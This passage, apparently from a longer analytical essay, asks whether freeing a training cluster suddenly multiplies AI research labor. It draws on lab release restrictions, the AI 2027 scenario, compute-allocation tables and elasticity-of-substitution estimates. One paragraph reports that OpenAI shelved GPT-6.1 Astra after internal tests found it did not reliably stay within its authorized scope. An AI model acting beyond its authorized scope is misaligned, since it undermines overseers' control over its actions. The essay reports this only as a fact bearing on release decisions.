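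OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how R can rise in steps. Astra was the first model OpenAI had classified as reaching the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules. On September 3, OpenAI gave access to a limited set of organizations. It said that paying ChatGPT users and customers using its models through its API, Microsoft or Amazon would get access over the coming days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The rules therefore delayed Astra by days for most work, but kept the supply of labor for advanced security work small regardless of how many chips were available.

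Anthropic had already limited a model in a similar way. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts noted that only Anthropic's engineers and outsiders working on cybersecurity could use Mythos, Anthropic's best model. A limited release also spares a company short of chips from serving everyone at once, so outsiders can't always tell whether the company is limiting a model out of caution or because of the shortage. For GPT-4.5, Altman had said openly that the reason was a lack of chips.

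The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release to the public in October 2026 but shelved after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Reuters reported the decision on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal. For outside customers R was zero, so extra hardware and demand made no difference. If the run that produced the model freed a cluster, OpenAI could still have used the chips to serve GPT-6 Astra or other older models. AI labor would then have grown with the added hardware, but its abilities would have been those of models customers already had.

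## Evidence from AI labor used inside the laboratories

The most dramatic forecasts of a sudden AI workforce place it inside a laboratory, which can use a new model for its own research without customers or a public release. In these forecasts, copies of the model write code, run experiments and improve the methods for training the next model. Better methods let the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which improve the methods further. Anthropic's June 2026 report on the subject considers a future in which 100-person companies could do the work of 100,000-person organizations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

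### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known worked example is AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. In it, a fictional leading company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027. Together they do as much coding as 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million top programmers.

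All this labor makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding. The scenario compares OpenBrain's security in early 2026 with that of a 3,000-person company. If OpenBrain had about that many employees, the copies multiplied its labor about 500-fold. The scenario also attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old pace, overall progress is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 = 2.5 times as fast as before.

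One of the co-authors, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how a company like OpenBrain would divide its hardware.

| Use of compute | 2024 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies for research | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| Training runs | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 20% | 13% |
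| Monitoring | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Copies running at once | | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | | 230 | 430 |

In early 2027 the 6% amounts to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.3 per copy. DeepSeek ran about 51 streams on one chip, but Dean's copies run a far larger model, and each generates text about eleven times as fast as a DeepSeek stream.

The scenario's huge AI workforce doesn't come from a freed training cluster. Dean has most of the AI copies running on chips specialized for inference. OpenBrain never stops training, and updates the weights of Agent-2, the model before Agent-3, every day using data that the previous day's version generated. If OpenBrain moved all its training chips to running copies in early 2027, it could run about six times as many. Dean keeps the share of compute used to run copies at 6% because a higher share would give the company plenty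 of research labor but too few chips for experiments.

Dean's 4% figure for experiments in 2024 looks too low. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute that year, which leaves much more for experiments and other research. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, though.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform, roughly a seventh of the number in the scenario. It also said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic defined this category as work that Claude does under human supervision, and used its own models to rate the work. Those models may overestimate Claude's part in a project. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at the time.

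Under the earlier rough assumption about Anthropic's models, the chips from one final training run could host about 400,000 streams. If so, Anthropic could have run many more agents by taking chips from other work, and evidently considered that work more valuable. But agents with long contexts may need so much more hardware that this comparison doesn't hold.

More AI labor has not yet sped up Anthropic's progress in proportion. Its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but the company said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. This is partly because people still have to check the code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review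 has become the bottleneck. If Anthropic's measure of its pace includes gains from added hardware, and *AI 2027* is right that algorithms supply half of progress, Anthropic would have to triple its rate of algorithmic progress to double its overall pace.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday. This is about 25 hours, or one agent per person running day and night. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

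The agents still need a lot of help. Over six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes, so the results may not represent work that is hard to check. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

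Agents' need for human help limits how many copies a laboratory can use. Suppose an agent works for two hours on a task, and a researcher spends 30 minutes describing it, correcting the agent and checking the result. The researcher can then keep four agents busy, however many chips the company has free. A new model that needed only five minutes of attention would raise the number to 24. If supervision is the limit, a better model would increase the number of agents a laboratory can use even if no hardware came free, but a freed cluster alone would not.

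### How copies and experiments compete for chips

A more basic objection, which would apply even if the copies needed no supervision, is that testing ideas uses chips that could otherwise run copies. AI researchers alternate between thinking and testing. They have an idea, write the code for it, and train a model, often a small one, to see whether the idea works.

If a laboratory doubles the number of AI copies it runs but keeps the same number of chips for experiments, each copy has half as many chips for testing. The copies produce ideas faster than the laboratory can test them, so each extra copy adds less than the one before. Taking chips from experiments to run the extra copies makes the shortage of chips for testing worse.

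How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace testing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. A higher σ means one can replace the other more easily.

Suppose a laboratory has a freed cluster of 100,000 chips, each able to run 50 copies. Suppose also that the best split puts 15,000 chips into running copies and 85,000 into experiments, close to Dean's ratio of 6 to 35 for late 2027. If N is the number of copies and E the number of experiment chips, research output relative to the best split is

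$$\left[0.15\left(\frac{N}{750{,}000}\right)^{\rho} + 0.85\left(\frac{E}{85{,}000}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The table gives the result for three values of σ. The formula can't be applied directly at 0 and 1, so those columns use its limits.

| Chips running copies | Copies | Chips for experiments | Output, σ = 2.58 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
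| 5,000 | 250,000 | 95,000 | 98% | 93% | 33% |
| 15,000 | 750,000 | 85,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 2.5 million | 50,000 | 88% | 76% | 59% |
| 90,000 | 4.5 million | 10,000 | 53% | 21% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 5 million | 0 | 30% | 0% | 0% |

In every column, running 250,000 copies produces more research than filling the cluster with 5 million. A laboratory that wanted to speed up its research would therefore run fewer copies than its hardware allows.

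The same model implies a limit on how much research output can rise when a training run ends. With the best split, research output is proportional to the number of chips, whatever the value of σ. If final runs take a tenth of development compute, freeing that tenth raises research output by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The effect would have been larger for GPT-4.5. By the earlier estimates, OpenAI had roughly 206,000 H100-equivalents for development at the time, and the run used 40,000 to 100,000 of them. Freeing them would have multiplied research output by 1.2 to 1.9 until the next run needed the chips. These figures overstate the gain because the model leaves out human researchers, whose number doesn't rise when a run ends.

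OpenAI has published data on where some of its chips went after a restriction on Astra freed them, though its announcements of the August training pause left this out. On August 7, OpenAI required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in question, that the restriction freed about 15% of them, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

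Researchers thus found other training and experiments for most of the chips within a week. The data covers only reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI used the remaining chips to run AI copies for its staff. It does show that many other projects are ready to use any free chips, and a surge of AI labor would have to compete with them.

### Whether copies can make each experiment worth more

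Proponents reply that the laboratory can use extra thinking to get more from the same experiments. Copies could choose more promising ideas, find bugs before a run wastes thousands of chip-hours, or design small tests whose results also hold for large models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) include the last possibility in their model. If researchers can learn enough from tests a thousandth the size of a frontier training run, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many useful experiments.

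A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't create lasting acceleration, however large it is. As models grow, the small tests have to grow with them, unless copies keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small ones. Likewise, if half of a laboratory's experiments failed because of avoidable mistakes, perfect bug-finding would double the number of useful ones, but only once. Choosing better ideas could help for longer, though *AI 2027* predicts that this kind of judgment will be hard to train, and agents at OpenAI rarely exercise it.

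Copies can also substitute for hardware by writing software that serves a model with less compute, which frees chips for experiments. In its account of how it made GPT-5.6 more efficient, OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with making several of the improvements autonomously. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that if low-level code already runs at 50% efficiency, improving it can at most double its speed. They expect AI to help most with tasks like these, where checking results takes few resources, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Progress could then surge until the harder parts limit it.

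Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If compute and labor substitute easily for each other, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee, and they did. This gave an estimate of 2.58, the value in the table's most favorable column.

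The companies were also training much larger models, so they may have needed more compute for each experiment. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near frontier scale instead of raw compute, each experiment had become more expensive relative to pay, and the estimate fell to −0.10, in the table's least favorable column. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

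The feedback argument depends heavily on which of these estimates is right. If σ is above 1, AI copies that improve algorithms could cause explosive growth in algorithm quality, as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, this would happen only if ideas were becoming so much easier to find that human researchers alone could cause the same explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

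Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the question. They had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of near-frontier experiments, and that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their data also predates the heavy use of AI labor in research. Laboratories could answer the question directly by giving some teams more copies of the AI and others more chips, then comparing the results.

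### Estimates of how strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI has to help research for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research effort gained per point} \times 6.5 > 1$$

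A model gains 6.5 index points when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year in the data they used.

Research effort therefore has to rise by at least 15% per index point to keep each round of improvement as strong as the last without more people or hardware. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points, and seven gains of 15% almost triple research effort, which is roughly enough to triple efficiency again.

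Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. By then, Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2% to 4% per point by the same method. A gain of 15% per point would have required the 16 points to make researchers about nine times as productive.

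The conclusion that feedback is currently too weak is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their figure of 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster as laboratories have added AI labor, which would push the threshold back up. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

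They also describe a way to estimate the gain from a laboratory's spending. A company that divides its budget efficiently spends on each input in proportion to what that input adds. The gain per point then equals the share of research spending that goes to running copies, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3 that describes the extent to which better models can replace additional copies. With the higher number, running copies would have to take just over half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. With the lower number, even the entire budget would fall slightly short. If Dean's 6% figure for compute is a fair guide to the share of spending, the gain would be only 1% to 2% per point.

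Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on running models for their own research. Company accounts include this cost in research spending. If a laboratory published the figure, outsiders could see whether copies of its models were displacing experiments.

Even feedback above the threshold wouldn't produce the surge described in the freed-cluster argument. Each round of feedback takes time, because copies have to find improvements and the laboratory has to train a model that uses them. Progress could become extremely fast this way, but the end of any one training run would not be especially important to it.

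### Whether internal use grows in steps

If new models suddenly created workforces, a laboratory's internal use of AI should jump when its staff get a new model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports one such jump. During internal testing of GPT-5.6, the average researcher's daily output tokens were more than twice the highest level seen with GPT-5.5.

The doubling between the peaks for two successive models may partly reflect the rapid growth of OpenAI's internal use. Internal agentic token usage rose about 22-fold in the six months before GPT-5.6's general release in July, which at a steady rate means doubling about every six weeks. But that total includes employees who had only just started using agents and people outside research. Use per researcher therefore probably grew more slowly, and part of the doubling between models may have been a real jump above the trend.

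Later figures fit smooth growth better than a sudden surge. Agents did fewer hours of work than people in OpenAI's research organization until June and 3.1 times as many by mid-August. That is similar to the earlier 22-fold pace, at which use would have risen about 3.6 times in two and a half months. The median researcher's agent use grew from a modest amount at the start of the year to more than $600 a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, calls OpenAI's chart of this increase the best illustration of how agents took off there during 2026. The heaviest tenth of users exceeded $7,000 a day, so the median researcher could still increase usage more than tenfold without a new model.

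Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is just as striking, but those two figures alone are consistent with either sudden jumps or gradual growth. Anthropic released several models during those months, and each could have raised the share sharply. The share could also have risen a little each week as staff learned what they could safely delegate.

Either way, internal use grew too fast to be called gradual. A workforce that doubles every six weeks is about 20 times as large after half a year, which would leave managers and regulators little time to adjust. But this growth didn't depend on a training cluster being freed. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so the company could increase it greatly by taking a modest number of chips from other research.
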